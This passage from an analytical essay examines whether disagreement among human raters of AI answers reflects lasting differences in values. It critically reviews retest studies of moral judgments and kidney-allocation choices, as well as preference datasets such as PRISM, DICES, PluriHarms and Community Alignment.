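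This shows that raters could disagree about values, but not that they do. The study compared GPT-4o's verdicts with one recorded human choice per pair and did not compare raters with each other. Its figures, like a 75 to 25 split between two answers, could therefore come from raters who each waver between the answers or from raters who consistently prefer different ones.

Raters also went against the consensus of the principles in 28.9% of consensus pairs in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. That seems too strong, because nobody had given the raters these 21 principles, and the raters may have cared about something not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When it chose the better answer overall in the raters' place, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus came from its own verdicts.

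Clearer instructions probably reduce disagreement. The HelpSteer2 team settled doubtful cases during collection, such as whether raters should consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging coherence. Agreement on coherence, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.17 to 0.39. But the team also removed unreliable raters and kept only the three closest judgments, so it is unclear how much the instructions contributed.

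Even long, detailed rules leave room for interpretation. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI models judged whether 5,000 answers complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers (kappas of about 0.34 to 0.50). The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversight. For example, the models disagreed about whether an answer that deliberately gives only part of the relevant information breaks a rule about being factual.

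### Disagreement produced by forced choice

Some disagreement appears only because raters must pick a winner. If four raters all find two answers equally good and choose at random, their choices will differ seven times in eight, even though the raters agree completely. Xu and colleagues likewise describe several raters choosing "tie" as shared indifference, not disagreement.

Raters often choose a tie when they can. About 26% of the judgments in MultiPref are ties, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. Among closely matched models, the median share of ties was 21%. Ties were less common when one model was clearly better, as one would expect if voters were reporting real indifference. But many preference datasets don't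 allow ties, and researchers often discard them from those that do.

A rater can also prefer one answer and still find the other acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested this with 20 raters in Malaysia, chosen to cover the country's main ethnic groups and several age bands. The researchers used discussions on Malaysian websites to generate prompts about contested subjects, including religion, language and regional identity. Three language models each answered every prompt. They were told to agree with the user, disagree or be diplomatic, but they often hedged on sensitive subjects regardless.

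Chua and colleagues analyzed 107 prompts, each with three answers. For each prompt, three randomly assigned raters judged each answer acceptable or not and briefly explained why. They could accept all of the answers or none. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two raters, so picking a single winner would have discarded at least one answer with majority support. The researchers call this support "hidden consensus" and argue that the discarded answers reflect coherent local, practical or cultural viewpoints.

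The 79% figure cannot support that conclusion by itself, because these raters accepted most of what they read. They gave 963 verdicts, and 625 of them, or 65%, were "acceptable". Suppose that every verdict had been an independent draw with that probability, p = 0.649, whatever the answer said. The chance that at least two of three raters accept a given answer would be

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.717,

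and the chance that at least two of a prompt's three answers reach that majority would be

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.805.

That predicts 86 prompts out of 107, and the study found 85. Under a stricter standard, independent verdicts would produce two or more unanimously accepted answers on 18% of prompts. The study found 21.5%, a difference well within chance for a sample of this size.

Chua and colleagues considered whether some raters were accepting answers indiscriminately. They found that the answers accepted by more lenient raters were no less likely to have majority support (r = −0.09). But the result would be the same if raters judged independently of one another. Once one rater has accepted an answer, it needs only one more vote, from either of the other two raters, for a majority. At the average acceptance rate, the chance of that is about 88%, no matter how lenient the first rater is.

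Thoughtful raters could also have produced these totals, especially if many of the answers were hedged and inoffensive, so the results don't mean that the raters judged at random. Evidence of distinct viewpoints would have to show that certain raters consistently accept one kind of answer and reject another. With 20 raters and three per prompt, the study is too small to test this well.

The written explanations are separate evidence, and they suggest that raters had reasons for their choices. In one example, about a village proverb, raters accepted an answer that read the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation and not a personal insult. In another, about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, they praised an answer for balancing moral principle against career obligations. But Chua and colleagues present only four such cases, as illustrations, and a reader anywhere could give reasons like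 "balanced" or "realistic". In all four, every rater accepted the winning answer, including those who supported the discarded one, so these cases don't show a clash between viewpoints.

The study does show how much a forced choice between two answers would have hidden. Each rater saw three answers per prompt, or three possible pairs. The reported numbers of acceptances imply that raters would have accepted both answers in 41% of those pairs and neither in 11%. Choosing a winner would have separated an acceptable answer from an unacceptable one only in the remaining 48%.

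One sign that raters differ in values is that a rater objects to the model giving the answer they didn't choose. Two raters who prefer different answers but find both acceptable have no such objection. Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which they prefer, would distinguish these cases but add one question per answer.

### How much could be about values?

In MultiPref, the three kinds of refusal most likely to involve values account for 16%, 5% and 20% of diverging pairs. Since one pair can have several causes, roughly 20% to 41% of diverging pairs involve at least one of the three. Diverging pairs make up 39% of the dataset, so these cases are roughly 8% to 16% of all pairs. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives 4% of diverging pairs and about 1% of all pairs.

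These ranges are uncertain because the researchers labeled few pairs by hand; in a sample of 50, 4% is two pairs. The ranges also include disagreements about refusals where raters differ over facts or tone rather than values, and leave out any differences in values that look like differences in style.

A much larger collection suggests a similar order of magnitude. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and had language models classify many of them. The models labeled 6% highly controversial and another 20% moderately controversial. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with about 91% of the labels. Almost three quarters of the pairs were requests for information or help with code, where conflicts of values are rare.

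Liu and colleagues also had people judge pairs again without AI tools and compared the results with earlier human-verified labels. The new judgments differed from those labels on 19% of objective pairs and 24% of subjective ones. Disagreement was therefore nearly as common on objective pairs, where values should hardly matter. The causes may still differ, since mistakes about code could explain the disagreement on objective pairs, and differences in outlook could explain part of it on subjective ones.

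On this evidence, only a minority of disagreements in general-purpose preference data could reflect lasting differences in values. They range from about one in 25 of the diverging pairs in HelpSteer2 to as many as two in five in MultiPref, depending largely on how many sensitive requests the dataset includes. Even if they are few, they could matter a great deal, because they include the cases where people disagree about whether a model should help with something that some of them think is wrong.

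## Would the same rater give the same answer again?

A rater who objects to an answer one week may accept it the next. If so, the objection did not reflect a lasting difference in values, even if the question was a moral one. Developers rarely ask raters the same question twice, but psychologists have asked people the same moral questions days or weeks apart, and a few AI researchers have begun to do the same. People in these studies usually repeated their judgments, but on hard cases they reversed about one in seven, and few reported having changed their minds for a reason.

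### Answers without opinions behind them

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. In a 1964 study described by Ghafouri and colleagues, he compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found only a weak correlation on several issues. Many people answered as if at random, apparently because they had no opinion to report. Survey researchers later suggested that such people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Even well-informed people can lack an opinion on a question they have never considered.

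A weak correlation between people's answers to the same question at different times doesn't alone prove that they have no real opinion, since people with firm opinions may read a vague question differently each time. Two other signs help to identify answers with no real opinion behind them, called non-attitudes. These answers don't predict what people do, and they don't fit with people's answers to related questions.

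The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked because they don't have a complete ranking of options in their heads. One piece of evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B but give B the higher number when they rate the two on a scale. The political scientist John Zaller explained shifting political opinions similarly. He argued that people hold many considerations that point in different directions, and answer from the ones that come to mind. A constructed preference therefore carries some information about what a person cares about, unlike a non-attitude, which is an answer with no real opinion behind it.

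Moral judgments can reverse in the same way. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 719 people, who judged two ways of sacrificing one person: killing them directly to save many others, or causing their death indirectly to save only a few. People who judged each act separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who judged the acts together rated the indirect one as worse. The reversal also appeared when the same people did both tasks. This matters for preference data because raters score answers one at a time for some datasets and choose between two answers for others.

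Wording also affects moral judgments, but most studies of this gave each wording to a different group, so they can't show how many people would change their answers. If approval is ten points lower under one wording, it could be that one person in ten would switch, or that many would switch in both directions and mostly cancel out. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) therefore tested four kinds of wording effect by showing both versions to the same people. It concluded that the results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable.

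### Moral dilemmas a week apart

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) measured how often people change their moral judgment of the same case. Its 288 participants, nearly all British, judged six dilemmas in which someone could save five people by causing another person's death. They answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognize.

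The correlation between the first and second ratings averaged 0.66. Participants changed their rating by at least one point in 49% of cases, and in 14% they reversed their judgment by crossing the midpoint. The reversal rate ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The average reversal covered 3.6 of the 6 points between the ends of the scale, so most were not small shifts around the middle. In another 11% of cases, participants moved onto or off "neither".

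These people were not answering at random, or they would have reversed about half of their judgments. But 54% of participants reversed at least one judgment. Most of them reversed only one (33% of all participants), and only about 5% of participants reversed three or more, so excluding a few unreliable people would have removed only a small part of the instability.

Participants may have had good reasons to change their answers. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited them back for a third round a week later, and 241 gave usable answers. The researchers expected a change made for a reason to last. But the odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high for judgments that had already reversed once as for those that had not. They took this as evidence that the changes did not generally persist.

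That conclusion is too strong. With 14% of judgments reversing the first time and 12% the second, fivefold odds imply that roughly a third of the reversed judgments reversed again. If raters were only wavering between two sides, with each answer an independent draw from the same leanings, the third answer would be as likely to match the first as the second, and half would have reversed again. Some of the changes may therefore have lasted, although waverers who chose "neither" in the third round would also have lowered the share that reversed again.

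The participants' own reports are better evidence against reasoned change. Nearly half said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them outside the study, but only 16% said they had changed their minds as a result. The people who said this and whose ratings did change accounted for 17% of all rating changes between the first two rounds and 19% of reversals, hardly more than their share of the sample. People can be wrong about why they changed their minds, but most participants whose ratings changed didn't attribute the change to thought or discussion.

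The third round also included tests of open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking and the tendency to check a first answer. None of them predicted who would shift, and two were only very weakly linked to reversals, in opposite directions. People also didn't seem to be growing more confident, since when they moved without changing sides, they were about as likely to move towards the middle as towards an extreme.

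### Are general attitudes more stable?

Dilemmas set one moral concern against another, so people might judge them less consistently than they judge general moral statements. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks how far people agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, when people answered it twice, one study found correlations between 0.68 and 0.82, and another between 0.46 and 0.75. The correlation for the dilemmas, 0.66, falls within the combined range.

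These comparisons probably favor the questionnaires, because a questionnaire score averages several answers, so random changes partly cancel out, while the 0.66 comes from correlations for single dilemmas. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) more directly compared dilemmas with individual statements from two general moral questionnaires, and all of them performed similarly on three measures of stability. Asking people whether they agree with general moral statements is therefore not a reliable way to avoid the instability in their judgments about cases.

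If people's values were gradually changing, their scores on the same test should match less well after a longer gap. *Moralized Rationality* describes a scale for how far people treat relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter. People's first and second scores correlated at 0.75 after two months and 0.79 after four, with about 100 people in each group. That pattern fits momentary variation around a steady attitude better than it fits a gradual change in values.

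### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used a task closer to preference data. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the patients differed in years of life gained, time on the waiting list, number of elderly dependents, expected working hours and obesity. A companion paper, *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024), explains that participants knew the patient who missed out would probably die within a year.

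Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could complete ten sessions in two weeks. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. The researchers designed three of these pairs to be easy and three to divide people. They analyzed the participants who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

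In the second study, participants made their usual choice more than 99% of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive ones. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on every repeated pair. Two answers from the same person are more likely to differ than one answer is to depart from that person's usual choice. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give two different answers with probability 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. Averaged over all participants, including those who never changed their answers, the published figures imply about a 17% to 20% chance that two answers to the same divisive pair will differ.

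Boerstler and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Haste.** If people wavered because they rushed, slower answers should have been more stable, but they weren't. On the divisive pairs, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. On one pair, the averages were 13.7 and 9.1 seconds.
- **Too much information.** Participants might have struggled to compare many features at once. But on one easy pair the patients differed in all five features, as they did on the divisive pairs, and participants were still 99% stable.
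- **Close calls.** The researchers estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. The closer the two scores, the less stable the participant's choice (a correlation of 0.43 between the score gap and stability on the divisive pairs).

The researchers found clear support only for the third explanation, and the test was partly circular. They estimated the weights from all of a participant's choices, including those on the repeated pairs, so giving different answers to the same pair would itself have made it look like a close call.

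Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem in a follow-up with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. They estimated the weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and answers were still less stable on closer calls. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

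If people waver mainly because the choices are close, their wavering does not show that they have no values. A participant who cares about both years of life and time spent waiting may waver when the two nearly balance, yet always give the same answer when one patient has a clear advantage.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session. In the second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on about 73%. These figures are weak evidence that people differ almost as much from their earlier selves as from strangers, because the single-session models learned from at most 60 answers each, while the models used to compare different people learned from up to 600. Even a simulated participant who always followed the same rule reached only 89%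 agreement between sessions.

Some people in the follow-up relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone, and also need to ask them for their reasons.

### Repeated judgments of AI answers

Retests on ordinary AI answers are rare and small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A tie the second time counted as a change, so the figures might have been higher if people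 had been forced to choose. Even so, 68% is low for people judging answers to their own questions, and the results suggest that many slight preferences are close to random.

Raters were more consistent on other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how alike two AI answers were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their new score was always within one point of the original. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), one rater per language checked narration that describes what is on screen. These raters agreed substantially with themselves on overall quality (kappas of 0.72 and 0.80), but their self-agreement on whether a description left a gap in the context was as low as 0.04. A rater who is reliable on one question may therefore be unreliable on another about the same material.

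### Inconsistency in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot answers. For *PluriHarms* (2026), each of 100 raters scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar prompts that the same rater had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

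Neither figure is a true retest result. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. Where the answers differed, the raters may have liked one more than the other. PluriHarms contained no identical prompts.

The researchers then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the AI model were all the same. They sorted these into their four types of response:

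| Type | Cases | Example | The rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

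The 2% figure applies only to these 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores were inconsistent. A rater with a settled preference would have given similar scores both times and would not have been included in the sample, so the figure doesn't measure how common genuine preferences are in the whole dataset.

The sorting also depended on the researchers' interpretation. One criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The researchers decided that nobody could have one about greetings and similar exchanges, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. But a rater who moved the slider carelessly could have produced the same scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't observe what raters were thinking.

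PluriHarms tested whether raters responded to wording, but used only seven pairs of prompts, three of which the researchers considered equally harmful. On these three, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

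A difference that large is hard to defend, but the average rater also scored the first request 15 points higher. Many raters may have seen a real difference between the requests, for example because the first asks for explicit steps. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Since nobody scored the same prompt twice, the test can't separate the effect of wording from a rater's ordinary inconsistency.

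### The 18.6% of harm verdicts

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether the prompt is harmful. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a group. They divided this by the variation in random selections of the same rater's scores, and counted raters with high ratios as inconsistent. Again, this measure does not come from repeated questions.

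A rater could have a high ratio for good reasons, since the prompts in a group differ. Someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question about self-harm from a dangerous request will look less consistent than someone who scores everything on the subject near 100. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues instead interpret the gap as evidence that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient.

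To count the flips, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone. If all 150 prompts were included, that is 11%, not the headline 18.6%. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of 150. That is close to the headline figure, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

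Some flips would probably occur whichever half they removed, because the dataset's designers deliberately included prompts on which people disagree. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 flips were related to consistency. The result does show that verdicts from five raters can depend heavily on who they are.

### Correcting disagreement for slips

If researchers know how often raters disagree with themselves, they can estimate how much disagreement would remain without slips. A simple version applies to a choice between two answers. Suppose each rater has a settled choice but picks the other answer with probability e, and that all raters slip independently and at the same rate. Define three quantities:

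- D is the chance that two different raters disagree.
- r is the chance that one rater gives different answers on two occasions.
- L is the chance that two raters' settled choices differ, which is the disagreement that would remain without slips.

A rater's two answers differ if exactly one is a slip, so r = 2e(1 − e). Two raters can disagree in two ways. Their settled choices may differ, and either neither slips or both do, which has probability L(1 − r). Or their settled choices may be the same and exactly one of them slips, which has probability (1 − L)r. Adding these gives

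D = L(1 − r) + (1 − L)r = r + L(1 − 2r),

which rearranges to

1 − 2D = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2L).

Suppose D = 0.40, an invented figure, and r = 0.14, the reversal rate from the moral dilemmas. Then L = (0.40 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.28), or about 0.36, so slips account for little of the disagreement. Subtracting 0.14 from 0.40 would give 0.26, which is too low because slips can also hide disagreement by making a rater agree with someone whose settled choice is different. If all raters share one settled choice, L is 0 and D equals r, which means raters disagree with one another as often as with themselves.

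One of the kidney pairs comes close to these numbers. About 72% of answers favored one patient, which gives a D of about 0.40, and the participants' stability implies an r of about 0.17. The formula gives an L of about 0.35, so most of the disagreement between people on that pair seems to have been stable over two weeks.

The formula can mislead when raters slip at different rates. In the earlier example where half the raters always pick A and half toss a coin, D is 0.375 and r is 0.25. The formula returns an L of 0.25, as if about 15% of raters had a settled preference for B, when none do. Real raters also differ in consistency. On another of the divisive kidney pairs, 20 participants always gave the same answer, while four split their answers almost evenly.

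More complex methods drop this assumption. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates a separate error rate for each rater. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes "disagreement deconvolution", which tests a model against each rater's own stable label instead of the majority's. But unless raters answer the same question more than once, a method that estimates individual error rates may misclassify a consistent dissenter as a careless rater.

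D and r must also come from the same people doing the same task. OpenAI's contractors disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, while the ten people judging answers to their own questions changed their preference 32% of the time. Combining those figures would give a negative L, which is impossible.

### Stable but unreflective answers

Even a perfect estimate of L would include consistent choices that people would change if they thought about them. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat alone would cost $1.10, so the right answer is 5 cents. According to *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?*, only 17% of 3,428 people solved all three puzzles in the test that includes this one. Someone who never checks the sum could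 answer 10 cents every week and so have perfect retest consistency.

Moral questions rarely have an answer that anyone can check, but a rater's first reaction to them can be just as consistent as to questions that do. For example, a rater may mark every answer about drug doses as harmful because the subject sounds dangerous. They would give the same rating on any day and however the question was worded, yet might change their mind after considering a nurse who needs to recognize an overdose.

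Asking the question more often would not reveal this, and it may create other problems. *Upon Repeated Reflection* warns that people who see the same puzzle many times may remember the answer, hear it from others or look it up. Similarly, a rater who remembers an earlier choice may repeat it just to appear consistent.

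## Do the lasting differences follow raters' backgrounds and values?

Retests can't show whether a rater's steady answer expresses a value, a taste, a habit or a fixed misunderstanding. But if stable disagreement comes from values, knowing what raters value should help predict their judgments. Several research teams have built datasets to test this by recording raters' backgrounds and, in some cases, what they say they value. So far, raters' backgrounds predict their judgments only weakly. Raters' earlier judgments predict their later ones better, but that doesn't show whether values are the reason.

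### Datasets that record who the raters are

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person filled in a survey about their background, described their values in their own words, and scored how important various chatbot qualities were to them. Participants then held about six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were to be about something important to the participant, and two about something that divides their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

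For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead had many people judge the same conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. *PluriHarms* adds questionnaires about raters' values, moral views and empathy. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe the largest of these collections, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Its raters came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and made 233,319 choices, each among four answers.

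| Dataset | Raters | What they judged | Raters per item | Recorded about raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | Answers to their own messages | 1 | Background, stated preferences, own description of values |
| DICES-990 | 173 (India and US) | Safety of 990 conversations | 60–70 | Mainly country and gender |
| DICES-350 | 123 (US) | Safety of 350 conversations | 123 | Race, gender, age |
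| PluriHarms | 100 (US) | Harmfulness of 150 prompts | 100 | Background, values, moral views, empathy |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Answers to shared prompts and their own | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Background, and reasons for 44% of choices |

PRISM has the richest information about individuals, but two people in it rarely judged the same thing. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this by clustering messages that different people had worded almost identically. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people had asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed within these clusters, but they had often seen answers from different models.

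### How much do backgrounds explain?

Researchers usually report the percentage of the variance in ratings that a set of traits explains. At 0%, knowing the traits doesn't help predict the ratings, and at 100%, the traits predict them perfectly.

*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) measured how much raters' traits explain their scores in ten sets of ratings of short texts, covering toxicity, politeness, irony and similar qualities. After each text was given its own average score, raters' traits explained a further 0.5% to 10.6% of the variance, with a median of about 3%. By comparison, personal traits and attitudes explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. Between 25% and 70% of the variance in the text ratings was explained by neither the texts nor the traits. That remainder includes the effects of unmeasured values,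 personal readings of the text and inconsistent rating.

The results for *PluriHarms* are similar. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved a danger to children, explained 27% of the variance in harm ratings. Raters' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% in a model where one trait could change the effect of another. Raters who had seen more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. The 6.9% may be too high, because all 15,000 ratings came from 100 people and the model used 24 predictors. With so few people, some combinations of traits will fit by chance. *PluriHarms* also pools the value questionnaires with the demographic questions, so there is no separate figure for values.

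Comparing a model that uses raters' traits with one that uses their individual identities shows how much people differ beyond their groups. *iNews* (2025) made this comparison for ratings of how strongly news stories affected people emotionally. The stories alone explained 13.1% of the variance. Adding a long list of personal traits raised this to 28.6%, and using each rater's identity raised it to 31.7%, leaving about two thirds of the variance unexplained. The traits therefore captured most of the consistent differences between raters, though a long enough list of traits can come close to identifying people individually.

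Nationality explained little in a survey that Zhang and colleagues ran before collecting Community Alignment. They showed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries, everyday requests such as ideas for a story or a wedding toast. Most of the requests came with answers that varied along one of two value dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. Choices varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was much the same in all five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar because the requests were so ordinary, whereas the World Values Survey covers subjects like God and abortion.

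The variation within countries is weaker evidence of differing values than it seems. Each person saw 20 requests, about seven of which would have concerned each dimension. The researchers scored a traditional answer 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1, then averaged each person's choices. Someone who chose at random among these three answers seven times would have a one in four chance of averaging below a third or above two thirds. Random choices would also produce averages that cluster in a single peak around "balanced" and are distributed similarly in every country, which is roughly what the survey found. The evidence would be stronger if people who chose the traditional answer to one request tended to choose it for others. An earlier exploratory study does give some support to the idea that values were involved. About 200 people per country wrote their own ideal answers, which differed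 especially along these two dimensions.

### What a small percentage can hide

A trait can explain little variance and still matter a great deal. Suppose 60% of one group call an answer harmful and 40% of another equally large group do. The majorities in the two groups reach opposite verdicts, yet group membership explains only 4% of the variance. (The groups' rates each lie 0.1 from the overall rate of 0.5, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, out of a total of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.)

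Large differences between groups can also cancel out. Hu and Collier assumed that a trait raises or lowers a rater's scores by the same amount on every text. Their regression can detect that one group is stricter overall, but it may miss a difference in values that makes each group stricter about different things. Suppose one group gives a harm score of 80 to any answer that overrides an elderly parent's wishes and 20 to any that leaves the parent at risk, while the other group does the reverse. If there are as many answers of each kind, both groups average 50. Group membership would then explain none of the variation in the regression, even though the groups' scores differ by 60 points on every answer.

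There is some evidence of such effects in practice. In *PluriHarms*, traits such as political affiliation slightly changed how much a danger to children raised a rater's score. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, in which raters' demographics correlated with how often they flagged anti-Black posts as offensive. The correlation was weaker for vulgar posts and for posts in African American English.

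Inconsistent answers limit how much any trait can explain. When people rated the same moral dilemma twice, a week apart, their two ratings correlated at 0.66 on average, so lasting traits could explain at most about two thirds of the variation between people on a typical dilemma.

Preference data is also limited because raters can only express a value if the answers differ on it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. But when the researchers sampled four answers at a time from each of 21 models, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that leaned traditional. Raters with very different religious views would often have had only secular answers to choose from, and probably would have chosen on length or tone. Asking a model to write four answers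 that "represent diverse values" in one go raised the figure to 60%, and Community Alignment used this method. In older datasets, similar answers may have hidden differences in raters' values.

### Do values predict judgments better than backgrounds do?

There is little evidence that asking raters about their values predicts their preferences better than demographics do, even though age or nationality is only a rough guide to what a person values. In PRISM, people's survey answers about which qualities mattered to them correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular response. Three of the ten datasets that Hu and Collier examined included raters' attitudes as well as demographics. Raters' traits explained 3.6%, 4.5% and 10.6% of the variance in ratings in those three, compared with 9.1% and 9.7% in two datasets with only basic demographics.

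In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's past ratings and write a short description of values that could explain them. They trained a second model to predict a rater's other ratings from this "value profile", and tested it on people whose ratings it had not seen in training. They compared its accuracy with that of models given the rater's demographics, the past ratings themselves, or no information about the rater.

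The profiles contained more useful information than demographics in four of the five datasets that recorded both. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party or ideology was a strong predictor. In the four largest datasets, which included DICES and a collection of moral judgments, the profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the ratings they summarized. Sorting the DICES raters into two profiles kept 60%, and when they were sorted into four, the profiles had nearly the same demographic makeup. This suggests that safety raters differ in a few systematic ways that their race, age and gender don't capture.

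It is less clear that those differences are values. The language model was prompted to describe values, so it would produce a value profile for any rater with a consistent pattern, whatever the cause. One of the two DICES profiles lists "High tolerance for offensive language", which could be a value, and "Narrow definition of toxicity", which is an interpretation of the question. Profiles from PRISM include "Appreciates simplicity", which is a taste. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same ratings and that the model may pick one arbitrarily.

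Results from *PluriHarms* point to the same problem. The paper tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could predict a person's harm scores. With no information about the person, its predictions were off by 26 points out of 100 on average. The error fell to 23 points with a written value profile and to 20 with 100 of the person's own ratings. The profile reduced the error by less than half as much as the ratings did. The ratings may have helped more partly because they reflect values the profile missed, but probably also because they show how the person uses the scale. A model can learn from examples that someone rarely goes above 60, which improves its predictions without revealing anything about what they find harmful.

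### When a difference between groups is not about values

Strong group differences also don't show whether disagreement reflects lasting differences in values. In one DICES conversation, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black raters more sensitive to the subject.

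That seems plausible, but it doesn't mean that the two groups value different things. Some raters may have missed the reference, in which case the reply would look like a friendly goodbye. Others may have found it offensive but answered "safe" because they took the question to be about physical danger. The gap could also be due to chance. Even if race made no difference, a gap this large between groups this small would occur in about 2% to 4% of comparisons, and the researchers chose this example from hundreds of conversations. Their statistical model of all 252 raters is better evidence that background matters. In that model, race and gender had strong effects in combination, and Indigenous and South Asian raters were especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was, though only ten of the raters were Indigenous.

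Excluding raters could distort such comparisons in the other direction. Homan and colleagues removed 31 raters as unreliable, after flagging people who answered unusually fast or slowly, repeated the same response, or disagreed with others unusually often. They checked each case by hand, but the flag for frequent disagreement would also have caught a careful rater with a rare moral view. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

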